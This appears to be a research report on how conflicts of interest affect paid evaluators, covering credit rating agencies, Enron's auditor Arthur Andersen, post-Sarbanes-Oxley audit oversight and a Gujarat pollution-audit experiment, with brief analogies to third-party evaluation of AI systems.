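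An issuer's size also mattered, because large issuers bring an agency more repeat business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that mortgage securities from large issuers paid higher yields during the boom of 2004 to 2006 than similar tranches from small issuers, and later fell further in price. Investors seem to have suspected that a AAA rating was less reliable when the issuer was large, but not strongly enough to avoid the larger losses. Other evidence suggests that many investors relied heavily on ratings. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found that prices followed ratings closely even where the ratings gave little extra information about which securities would default.

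### Could honest agencies have made the same mistake?

Forecasting errors can explain much of the disaster without a conflict of interest. The agencies say that they, like nearly everyone else, did not foresee how far house prices would fall. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, wrote in 2009 that the firm's assumptions drew on data going back to the Great Depression, but that prices fell more steeply than those assumptions allowed.

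Coval, Jurek and Stafford argued in 2009 that the safety of a senior tranche depends on inputs that nobody knew accurately, and that small errors in those inputs get magnified. Suppose that, for the pool described earlier, the agency assumes a default rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.05, and lets the bank sell 86% of the pool as AAA. The table shows what the AAA share should have been if those assumptions were wrong, and how likely the AAA tranche the bank sold would then be to take a loss.

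| True chance that a loan defaults | True correlation | AAA share the pool could support | Chance of a loss on the AAA tranche as sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 86% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 73% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 78% | 13% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 64% | 25% |

Getting the correlation wrong makes the AAA tranche about 50 times as likely to take a loss, even though the average borrower is no riskier than the agency thought. With both inputs wrong, the risk is 250 times as high. CDOs magnified the error further because they were built from the tranches that would fail first if house prices fell across the country. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, housing securities made up about 70% of the average CDO's assets, and tranches of other CDOs that also had housing exposure made up another 19%. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

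If all the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall, that shared error would also explain why they all gave AAA ratings to the same bad securities, which shopping can't explain. The banks' own losses are consistent with shared error too. By October 2008 Citigroup had written down $34.1 billion on CDOs of asset-backed securities, and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. A bank that knew the ratings were worthless would presumably have tried to hold fewer of these securities, although the people arranging the deals may have cared more about that year's bonus than about what the bank still held.

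It is not certain how bad the ratings of ordinary mortgage bonds were. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* uses actual payments through 2013 to calculate that AAA mortgage securities without government-backed guarantees had lost 2.3% on average. The subprime AAA securities did particularly well, and the paper calls the misrating of AAA securities "modest". A downgrade to junk reflects the agency's expectation of trouble, and investors can still get most of their money back. But a AAA bond is supposed to lose almost nothing, and some of these securities lost much more than the average. The result also provides little evidence about CDOs, which made up $218 billion of the $520 billion of crisis write-downs that Benmelech and Dlugosz list.

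An honest mistake about house prices doesn't easily explain why rating standards slipped when they did. Ashcraft and colleagues studied 3,144 mortgage deals from 2001 to 2007, nearly 90% of those issued, and estimated how much subordination each should have had given the loan risks visible at the time. By that measure, the agencies became stricter until 2004, then more lenient from early 2005 to mid-2007. Loans got much riskier in that second period, but the AAA share of each deal stayed about the same. The market was also busiest then and the agencies had the most fees to win, conditions under which Bolton and colleagues' model predicts inflated ratings. From 2002 to 2007, the three largest agencies doubled their revenue to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex securities, according to figures the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations presented in 2010.

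Deals with many loans to borrowers who had not documented their incomes also did worse than their ratings implied. Ashcraft and colleagues found this in every year's deals, including those issued well before the crash, so an agency that checked its old ratings could have noticed. They caution that none of this proves a conflict of interest. The ratings were still informative, since deals with more subordination generally did have worse loans. An agency could also have been slow to update its models because it was careless or short of staff.

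For ordinary mortgage bonds, the error about house prices probably explains most of the downgrades, with looser standards after 2004 making them worse. For CDOs, however, the agency made the AAA share an average of 12 percentage points larger than its own model supported, about as much as the correlation error takes away in the table's second row. The comparison is rough because the table's numbers are invented, but it suggests that discretion did damage on the same scale as a serious modelling mistake. No study has divided the losses between the two causes.

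It may not be possible to separate innocent error from commercial pressure cleanly. Benmelech and Dlugosz observe that issuers who know one agency's model is too lenient will take their business there, so an innocent error wins customers. The agency then has a reason not to look for the error, and its stricter rival has a reason to copy it. Moody's and S&P had very different correlation estimates, which could have shown each of them that nobody knew the right figure. A cautious agency would have responded by demanding more subordination and would have lost deals as a result.

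### What the agencies admitted

The US Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, alleging that it had defrauded investors by claiming its ratings were objective. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected decisions about its rating models, and that it had kept issuing high ratings as it became more aware of problems with the securities. It did not admit breaking the law. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for S&P's 2011 downgrade of US government debt.

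Moody's settled in January 2017 for almost $864 million with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had rated some securities by a more lenient standard than its published one, without making the difference generally known to the market. Moody's likewise admitted no legal liability, and said it stood behind the integrity of its ratings. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether either agency had knowingly inflated a rating to keep a client.

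## What happens to bond ratings when the payer or the number of agencies changes

In the mortgage market of the 2000s, large fees, competition between agencies and complex assets all coincided with a housing boom, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the inflated ratings. Corporate bonds allow cleaner comparisons because S&P once changed who paid it while its main rival did not, and in other cases a new agency grew while issuers kept paying as before.

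### When issuers start to pay

Moody's began charging corporate issuers for ratings four years before S&P did so in 1974, so Jiang and colleagues could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds under different payment models. Among bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. A recession would have affected both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed.

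S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.10 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars, which implies a bond of about $51 million. The effect is small compared with the inflation of CDO ratings.

S&P's switch to issuer fees in mid-1974 was a single event, so the effects of anything else it changed then would look like effects of the fees. S&P's higher grades may also have been better informed, because agencies consider a firm's confidential information only if the firm pays them (Becker and Milbourn 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*).

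Better information could explain why ratings rose for bonds of lower credit quality, since an agency probably learns most from confidential information when a firm's finances are shaky. Without a conflict of interest, it is harder to explain why ratings also rose where S&P could expect higher fees.

### How investor-paid agencies compare

Some agencies have charged investors in recent decades, so researchers can also compare the two payment models side by side. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that subscribers pay. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to spot firms heading for default. Its ratings still lagged after the researchers allowed for its preference for stable ratings, which could otherwise explain the delay.

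Rapid Ratings also ranked firms better by credit risk. The usual measure is the accuracy ratio, which is 1 if every firm that defaulted had a lower rating than every firm that survived, and 0 if the ratings were no better than chance. It depends only on the order of the ratings, so an agency can't improve its score by rating every firm more harshly.

However, Moody's and Rapid Ratings differ in much more than who pays them. Qin and Zhou (2025) widened the comparison in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* to three issuer-paid agencies and Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and its accuracy was similar or lower. Qin and Zhou conclude that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings. Egan-Jones did update its ratings more often, with fewer downgrades of several notches at once.

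Investors don't always want strict ratings either. Insurers must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an insurer that wants a risky bond for its high yield would prefer it to have a good rating. Fazeli (2020) found in a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which he interprets as catering to such investors. But a high yield can also mean that the market is too pessimistic about a bond and an upgrade is justified. Checking whether the upgraded bonds later defaulted more often than others with the same rating would help distinguish between these explanations.

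The evidence suggests that agencies rate bonds modestly higher when issuers pay them, mainly where the agency or the issuer has most to gain. It does not support ranking agencies by who pays them. If AI evaluation works the same way, knowing that a developer paid for a report would give a reader some idea of the likely direction of any error, but little idea of how good the work was.

### What happened when Fitch grew

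Regulators and politicians had long hoped that more competition would improve ratings, and Fitch's growth let researchers test this. Fitch dates from 1913 but stayed small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with another agency, IBCA, in 1997 and bought two more in 2000. In the median industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

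Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could check whether the ratings from Moody's and S&P changed most where Fitch gained most. They used data from 1995 to 2006 and controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in a given year. A 14-point rise in Fitch's market share was associated with an average rise of 0.19 steps in firms' ratings, equivalent to about one firm in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. When they also compared each firm with itself over time and controlled for its accounts, the estimate fell to about one firm in nine and was less certain statistically. For individual bonds, the estimate was one in 17.

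The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch's share was low, one version of the test showed that firms S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were 2.2 times as likely. Ratings also explained less of the variation in bond yields where Fitch's share was higher.

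Rating shopping can't easily explain this pattern. Moody's and S&P had a policy of rating essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the US, even if the issuer refused to pay, so an issuer could add a Fitch rating but not avoid the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the agencies' concern for their reputations, because a strong new rival reduces the future earnings that a good reputation brings. Feedback is also slow, because agencies first rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before they mature. Other researchers found that competition helped among stock analysts, but Becker and Milbourn point out that analysts make short-term predictions and that the investors who use their advice pay them indirectly.

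Something other than competition could have raised both Fitch's share and the ratings. For example, if an industry became safer in ways that its accounts didn't show, its firms might get better ratings and also turn to Fitch more often, even if competition had no effect on the agencies. Becker and Milbourn looked for such causes in several ways. Fitch's growth was not related to industries' profits or demand for debt, and the results held when they predicted its later market shares from its 1995 shares alone. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings*, controlled for industry effects that researchers can't observe directly and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

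The claim that Fitch's growth inflated ratings is therefore in serious doubt. The finding about defaults is separate, since ratings can become less informative without rising on average, but it compares the same industries and could have the same problem. Any effect on ratings was small, since even by Becker and Milbourn's own estimates, Fitch's growth in the median industry would have raised firms' ratings by only 0.2 to 0.3 steps.

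### Why a new agency might be stricter

Raymond McDaniel of Moody's told the US securities regulator in 2002 that new agencies had historically tried to win issuers by offering higher ratings. Moody's had an obvious interest in saying so, and S&P had recently tried to win American insurers by offering lower ratings. A.M. Best had for decades been almost the only agency rating these insurers' financial strength. S&P entered the market in the late 1980s, and between 1992 and the end of the decade the number of property and liability insurers with its full ratings rose from 25 to more than 250.

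Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) explain in *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* why a stricter agency could attract customers. A monopoly rating agency profits from using broad grades, which put strong and mediocre insurers together. The strongest insurers in each grade will therefore pay a new agency for a rating that sets them apart, if its grades are harder to get.

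To test this with a measure of quality independent of both agencies, Doherty and colleagues used insurers' regulatory accounts and a record of which insurers had failed to estimate each one's chance of becoming insolvent within a year. From 1989 to 1998, the average insurer with an S&P rating was 56% less likely to fail than the average insurer with an A.M. Best rating. The two agencies' average grades were very similar, so S&P held insurers to a stricter standard for the same grade. When both agencies rated the same insurer, their grades matched in 57.7% of cases. S&P's grade was lower in 38.3% and higher in 4.0%.

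This comparison could mislead, because insurers chose whether to approach S&P and presumably did so when they expected a good result. After correcting for that choice, Doherty and colleagues estimated that S&P's standard was 0.43 grades stricter than A.M. Best's. In 1992 A.M. Best split two of its broad grades, including the top one, so that its best clients could distinguish themselves without going to S&P. The timing suggests that A.M. Best was responding to competition but doesn't prove it.

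Insured companies and their brokers gave insurers a reason to want a strict grade. Brokers often wouldn't recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rated below A−. Insurers that sold mostly to businesses were more likely to seek an S&P rating than those selling home or car insurance, whose customers had more protection from state guarantee funds. No rule required an insurer to have a second rating. In the bond market, investors commonly had to hold bonds with two investment-grade ratings, which guaranteed Moody's and S&P much of their business whatever Fitch did. S&P also faced only one incumbent in insurance, A.M. Best, whereas Fitch faced two in bonds, and S&P already had a reputation in bonds to protect.

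Doherty and colleagues mainly measured the newcomer's standard, whereas Becker and Milbourn measured how the established agencies responded. Both studies could be right about their own markets.

Whether investors or issuers pay a new agency seems to matter more than the number of agencies. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk and its rating changes more informative. Egan-Jones may have chosen firms that investors were already worried about, which S&P would have watched more closely anyway. But the result makes sense if S&P had more to fear from a rival that could embarrass it than from one competing for the same clients.

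A lenient new agency does not always make the others more lenient. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government ratings from 2000 to 2016, reports that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a relatively lenient agency, did.

The evidence on competition alone therefore doesn't support a general rule that adding agencies makes ratings better or worse. A more useful question is why anyone would buy the new agency's rating, and the same question applies to a new AI evaluator. Some developers will want a hard test if customers will pay more for a system that passes it, but developers have little reason to choose the hardest test if customers accept any certificate.

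### Shopping by delaying a rating

Even when Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond, issuers have some room to shop, because a rating that arrives after the sale is too late for the first buyers. Kronlund estimated which agencies tended to rate each firm more generously than their rivals did. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that favoured the issuer, especially when a bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until the bonds had been sold. Bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to be downgraded and to default, so the favourable agencies were not simply better informed.

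Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009) concluded instead in *Tiebreaker* that issuers sought an extra rating mainly to satisfy rules that separate investment-grade bonds from junk. For example, Lehman Brothers' bond index classed a bond as junk if either Moody's or S&P did, until it switched to the middle of three ratings in July 2005. Fitch's rating could then decide the classification when the other two disagreed, which gave the issuer good reason to pay Fitch even if every investor knew why. Bongaerts and colleagues studied why issuers add another rating, whereas Kronlund studied which agencies' ratings appear when a bond is sold, so issuers may both shop for favorable ratings and add one to satisfy the rules.

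### Private ratings held by insurers

Insurers also buy private credit, loans that don't trade on the public bond market. A private rating may be visible only to the borrower, the lenders and their regulators, which removes much of what limits rating shopping in public bonds. Another agency can't easily publish an unrequested rating without access to the borrower's accounts, and no market price shows whether other investors doubt the grade. The insurer relies on the rating but also benefits from a high one, because it can then hold less capital. It therefore has the same mixed motives as the yield-seeking investors in Fazeli's paper, even when the borrower pays.

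Tricolor, an American car lender whose subprime loans backed securities, collapsed in 2025. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reports that the collapse fed concerns that private-credit ratings might be "systemically inflated" and raised questions about insurers' exposure to such deals. The rating agency KBRA had put Tricolor on watch for a downgrade before it collapsed. That counts in the agency's favour, but a warning shortly before a failure doesn't show that the original rating was sound.

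Firms can also have innocent reasons for using a less familiar agency. One investor told Alternative Credit Investor that their firm used other agencies because no single method covered every sector, and that it also had its own regulated rating capabilities. Tricolor is only one borrower, and some highly rated borrowers will fail even if the ratings are sound. If private ratings were systemically inflated, private loans would default more often than public bonds with the same grade over a period long enough to include a recession.

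## Auditors who depend on their clients' fees

A bond issuer can buy several ratings and show investors the best one, but a company normally has a single auditor for its annual accounts. A listed company in the US must also publish an audit opinion every year, so it can't withhold a bad one. Its power over the auditor comes from being able to hire another. Most companies keep the same firm for many years, so a partner who refuses to approve this year's accounts risks losing many years of fees.

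Consulting work adds to the pressure. Until 2002, accounting firms could sell an audit client computer systems, internal auditing and many other services on top of the audit. A company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it, and investors will wonder why. The company can also punish an inconvenient auditor by cutting back the consulting work, which attracts much less attention.

Many disputes between auditors and clients are about questions with more than one defensible answer, such as what an asset is worth when nobody trades it, or whether a partnership is really separate from the company that does business with it. So clients rarely need to ask an auditor to approve figures that both know are false.

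### Andersen's decisions about Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the US when it declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). It had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by dealing with outside partnerships, some of which its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran for profit. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had to judge whether these partnerships were independent enough for Enron to leave them out of its accounts.

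In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. Documents from the meeting, described by Fox News (2015), show that the partners knew Fastow was earning money from a partnership while working for Enron. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided they could manage the risks. Later that month Andersen gave Enron's 2000 accounts a clean opinion.

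The meeting doesn't prove that the fees decided the matter, since careful firms review their risky clients and the partners had identified the right risk. Andersen's treatment of Carl Bass is harder to defend. Bass, one of the partners who advised on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Sequence Inc. (2006), in a second-hand blog post, says that Enron's executives wanted him off their account and that the Andersen partners cared most about keeping the consulting work. Andersen removed Bass from Enron matters in March 2001. In August, Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, told Andersen of her serious concerns about the partnerships.

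Enron announced a $618 million quarterly loss on October 16, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began asking questions. According to SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*, Andersen officials told staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, which meant destroying documents, even though the firm knew an SEC investigation was imminent. The shredding continued until the SEC's subpoena arrived in November.

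A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) because the trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The Court remarked on "how little culpability the instructions required" (quoted in eDiscovery Law's *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen’s Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). The reversal came too late to revive the firm, as Hasnas notes in *The Significant Meaninglessness of Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The case was about the shredding of Enron-related documents, so neither the conviction nor its reversal settled whether Enron's fees had made Andersen's audits lenient.

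### Why Andersen's size did not protect its audits

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, had given a reason to trust such firms more than small ones. An auditor that already knows a client can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer could, so it makes a profit that it would lose if the client left, which gives the client some power over it. But an auditor that gives in may lose other clients if people find out, and a large firm has more clients to lose.

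Suppose each client is worth the same to the auditor, a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure drives every other client away. If a firm with ten clients issues a lenient report to keep one of them, its expected loss is 0.45 clients (5% of the other nine), so leniency is profitable. With 21 clients, the expected loss equals the one client kept, so leniency is no longer profitable. With 1,000 clients, the expected loss is about 50 clients.

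Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion. If revenue is a fair guide to profit, a chance of exposure above roughly one in 180 should have been enough to keep Andersen strict. Even if Enron had paid $100 million a year, the threshold would have been only about one in 90.

Andersen did lose everything, but the prospect didn't deter it. One reason may be that the firm didn't act as the single decision maker that DeAngelo's argument assumes. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, had built his career on that client, while the harm from a ruined reputation fell on thousands of partners around the world. The partners who served Enron therefore had good reason to want Bass gone, even though the firm as a whole had good reason to listen to him.

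The partners may also have expected a much smaller penalty. Andersen had audited Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company that overstated its profits by more than $1 billion in the 1990s. Andersen paid the SEC a $7 million fine over those audits in 2001 and kept most of its clients.

It isn't clear that loss of reputation destroyed Andersen, because the criminal indictment threatened its right to audit public companies. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell after it admitted shredding documents, and fell further for those audited by its Houston office. This suggests that investors trusted Andersen's audits less. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) replied that other news at the time, especially about energy companies, could explain the fall.

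Francis, an accounting researcher whose early studies suggested that large firms do better audits, says later work shows this is not always true. Size probably helps when the people a scandal would hurt also control the audit. Size doesn't help much with AI evaluations, because only a handful of companies train the most advanced systems. An evaluator that specialised in those companies could not reach 21 clients, so it would need some other business that depended on its reputation.

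### Shopping for an auditor

In opinion shopping, the audit version of rating shopping, a company looks for an auditor that will give it a better opinion. A company gains by switching if its chance of a bad opinion is 70% with its present auditor and 50% with a new one, even though it may still get a bad opinion. Many companies don't get better opinions after switching. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that opinion shopping fails, but these companies may still have improved their chances.

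Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used data on British companies to estimate what opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. He concluded that companies did shop successfully, because they would otherwise have received unfavourable opinions more often. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the same approach in the US and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Those dismissals came significantly later in the reporting period than others, which makes sense if companies acted once they expected an unfavourable opinion.

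Later studies suggest that success in shopping for a favorable audit opinion depends on the market. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, found that Spanish companies succeeded by changing audit firms but not by changing partners within a firm. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies were able to shop for clean opinions on their internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients.

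These results all rely on a statistical estimate of an opinion that was never issued, so they can't show what a particular company intended. A more favorable opinion may also be more accurate. *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, from Smith School of Business, describes a study of companies that moved to a different office of the same audit firm. They tended to get more favorable opinions on whether they could stay in business, but the researchers thought they moved mainly to find an office with the right expertise.

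### Whether consulting fees made auditors lenient

In 2000 the SEC tried to stop accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited. After heavy lobbying, it settled for weaker limits and a rule that companies disclose the fees they paid their auditors. The first disclosures came out in 2001, and two research teams used them to reach seemingly opposite conclusions.

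*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) looked for signs that companies had adjusted their profits. Companies that bought relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. They also had larger unexplained accruals, the part of profit that depends on accounting judgment and isn't explained by the company's circumstances.

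*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied companies in financial distress. An auditor that doubts a company will survive the next year is supposed to give a going-concern warning. If consulting fees bought leniency, companies that paid their auditors more for consulting should have received fewer warnings. The researchers found no such relation.

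Both results could be right, because auditors may have given in to clients where they were unlikely to be found out. When a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean opinion, everyone can see that the auditor gave no warning, and investors may sue. If an auditor accepts a slightly generous estimate of profit, it may never come to light.

However, when Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the first study with a measure of accruals that adjusted for each company's performance, most of the evidence of leniency disappeared. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) looked at whether companies later had to correct their accounts, a more direct sign that the accounts were bad. They found no clear link between corrections and the fees auditors received for designing financial computer systems or for internal auditing, and companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice had fewer corrections.

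The evidence that consulting fees corrupted the average audit is therefore weak. That evidence is less informative about audits of clients as valuable as Enron, because a rare disaster would barely change an average.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most auditors want to agree with the client, so they read ambiguous evidence in its favour while believing that they are being objective. They never weigh the fee against the risk of getting caught. Each small concession makes the next one harder to refuse, because refusing would mean admitting that the last one was wrong.

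Their argument draws on experiments about how people judge evidence when they have a side. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guessed what a judge would award, with a reward for accuracy, and then the pair tried to agree on a settlement. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants. When participants learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. The bias seems to have formed mostly while they read, so rewarding accuracy afterwards could not remove it.

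*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a similar bias among 139 professional auditors who judged several ambiguous cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though no real fee was involved.

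Little was at stake in these exercises, whereas a real auditor can lose a licence and has colleagues who review the work. In another experiment, King (2002) found that auditors' bias disappeared when they belonged to a group whose members expected one another to resist it. That is encouraging for firms with a strong professional culture, though at Enron the colleague who resisted lost his role.

If auditors' bias is unconscious, the threat of exposure deters them less than DeAngelo's argument implies, because auditors who believe the accounts are sound don't think they have anything to hide. Honest AI evaluators could likewise favor the developers who pay them without realizing it.

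### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, requires a committee of directors who are independent of management, rather than the managers themselves, to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. The Act also bans audit firms from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems, although they may still give tax advice if the committee approves. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, but the company can keep the same firm.

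Until then the profession had largely policed itself through firms' reviews of each other's work. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set audit standards, inspect firms and punish violations. Each year it inspects every firm with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

Inspection has the best evidence behind it. Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so only some auditors of US-listed foreign companies expected an inspection. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares them with the auditors who didn't. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of adjusting their profits. Clients paid both groups, so inspection seems to have improved audits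 without a change in who paid. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and that these firms had done worse audits than the ones that stayed.

Changing partners seems to matter less. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) found little sign that audits got worse during a partner's five years or improved when a new partner took over. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also did not end opinion shopping. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says* describes research on more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012, which suggests that troubled companies could still find a firm less likely to give a warning. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) notes that a company can also shop by keeping an amenable auditor, which a ban on switching would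 not prevent.

### The PCAOB in 2026

PCAOB inspectors review 50 to 60 audits a year at each of the Big Four firms, chosen by risk, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. Their most serious finding is that the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. They found this in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives 2025 rates of 5% each for Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY), 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG.

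CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the fall in the firms' rate of faulty audits reflects real improvement, since progress would normally slow as the rate approached zero. At about 55 inspected audits per firm, the latest fall means roughly 18 faulty audits across the four firms instead of 44, which is too big a change to be chance. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have chosen easier audits or judged them more gently. Inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they reviewed at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not become lenient with everyone. A second inspection of some of the same audits by a different team would help settle the question.

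People who rely on audits see only part of what PCAOB inspectors find. The inspection reports don't name the companies whose audits fell short. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also bars the board from publishing its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, as the board explains in its inspection report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026).

The SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 47 years at EY, CFO Dive reports, and the SEC's chair hopes for "sensible, efficient oversight". The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the PCAOB chair's pay by 52% (CFO Dive). In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes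 investor advocate and other offices*).

Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control and use individual audits mainly to check how that system works, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. This has some merit, because poor training or weak supervision can damage many audits that inspectors never sample. But a firm with excellent written procedures can still give in to a valuable client, and inspectors' criticisms of quality control stay secret for a year.

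In September the PCAOB (2026) also relaxed its new quality-control standard, partly to reduce costs. Among other changes, it dropped a requirement that the largest firms bring in an outsider to assess their quality-control systems. The SEC approved the amendments on November 2, according to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*.

Other proposals would reduce what auditors have to do. In May 2026, the SEC proposed new company categories that would free about 81% of reporting companies from having an auditor check their internal controls, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. Those companies make up only about 6.5% of the market by value, so the saving may be worth the risk. A senior SEC official also wants the PCAOB to scrap its own auditor-independence rules and rely on the SEC's, according to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*.

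Moore and colleagues expected reforms to weaken in this way. The public watches auditors only briefly after a scandal, while accounting firms care about the rules every year and keep lobbying. The changes of 2026 fit that pattern, although some of the old rules may have cost more than they were worth.

The client still pays the auditor. The audit committee acts for shareholders, but its members are directors of the company under audit. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal discussions with management still play a meaningful part in how they judge an auditor. Listed companies also pay most of the PCAOB's costs, but through a compulsory levy that they can't withhold if they dislike an inspector's findings.

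## Inspectors and certifiers chosen by the firms they inspect

Leniency is easier to detect in a pollution audit than in a financial audit or a credit rating, because someone else can measure the smoke from the same chimney a few days later. Researchers who suspect a financial auditor or a rating agency of leniency usually have to wait for a company to fail, or compare one opinion with another. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which engineering colleges repeated auditors' measurements in this way. At about half of the plants, the researchers also arranged for someone other than the plant to choose and pay the auditor.

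### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court required plants with high pollution potential to file an annual environmental audit with the state's pollution board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the plant and the board.

The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. The board could strike off an auditor for filing false reports. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Three former SEC chairmen had recommended compulsory rotation for auditors of American companies, without success.

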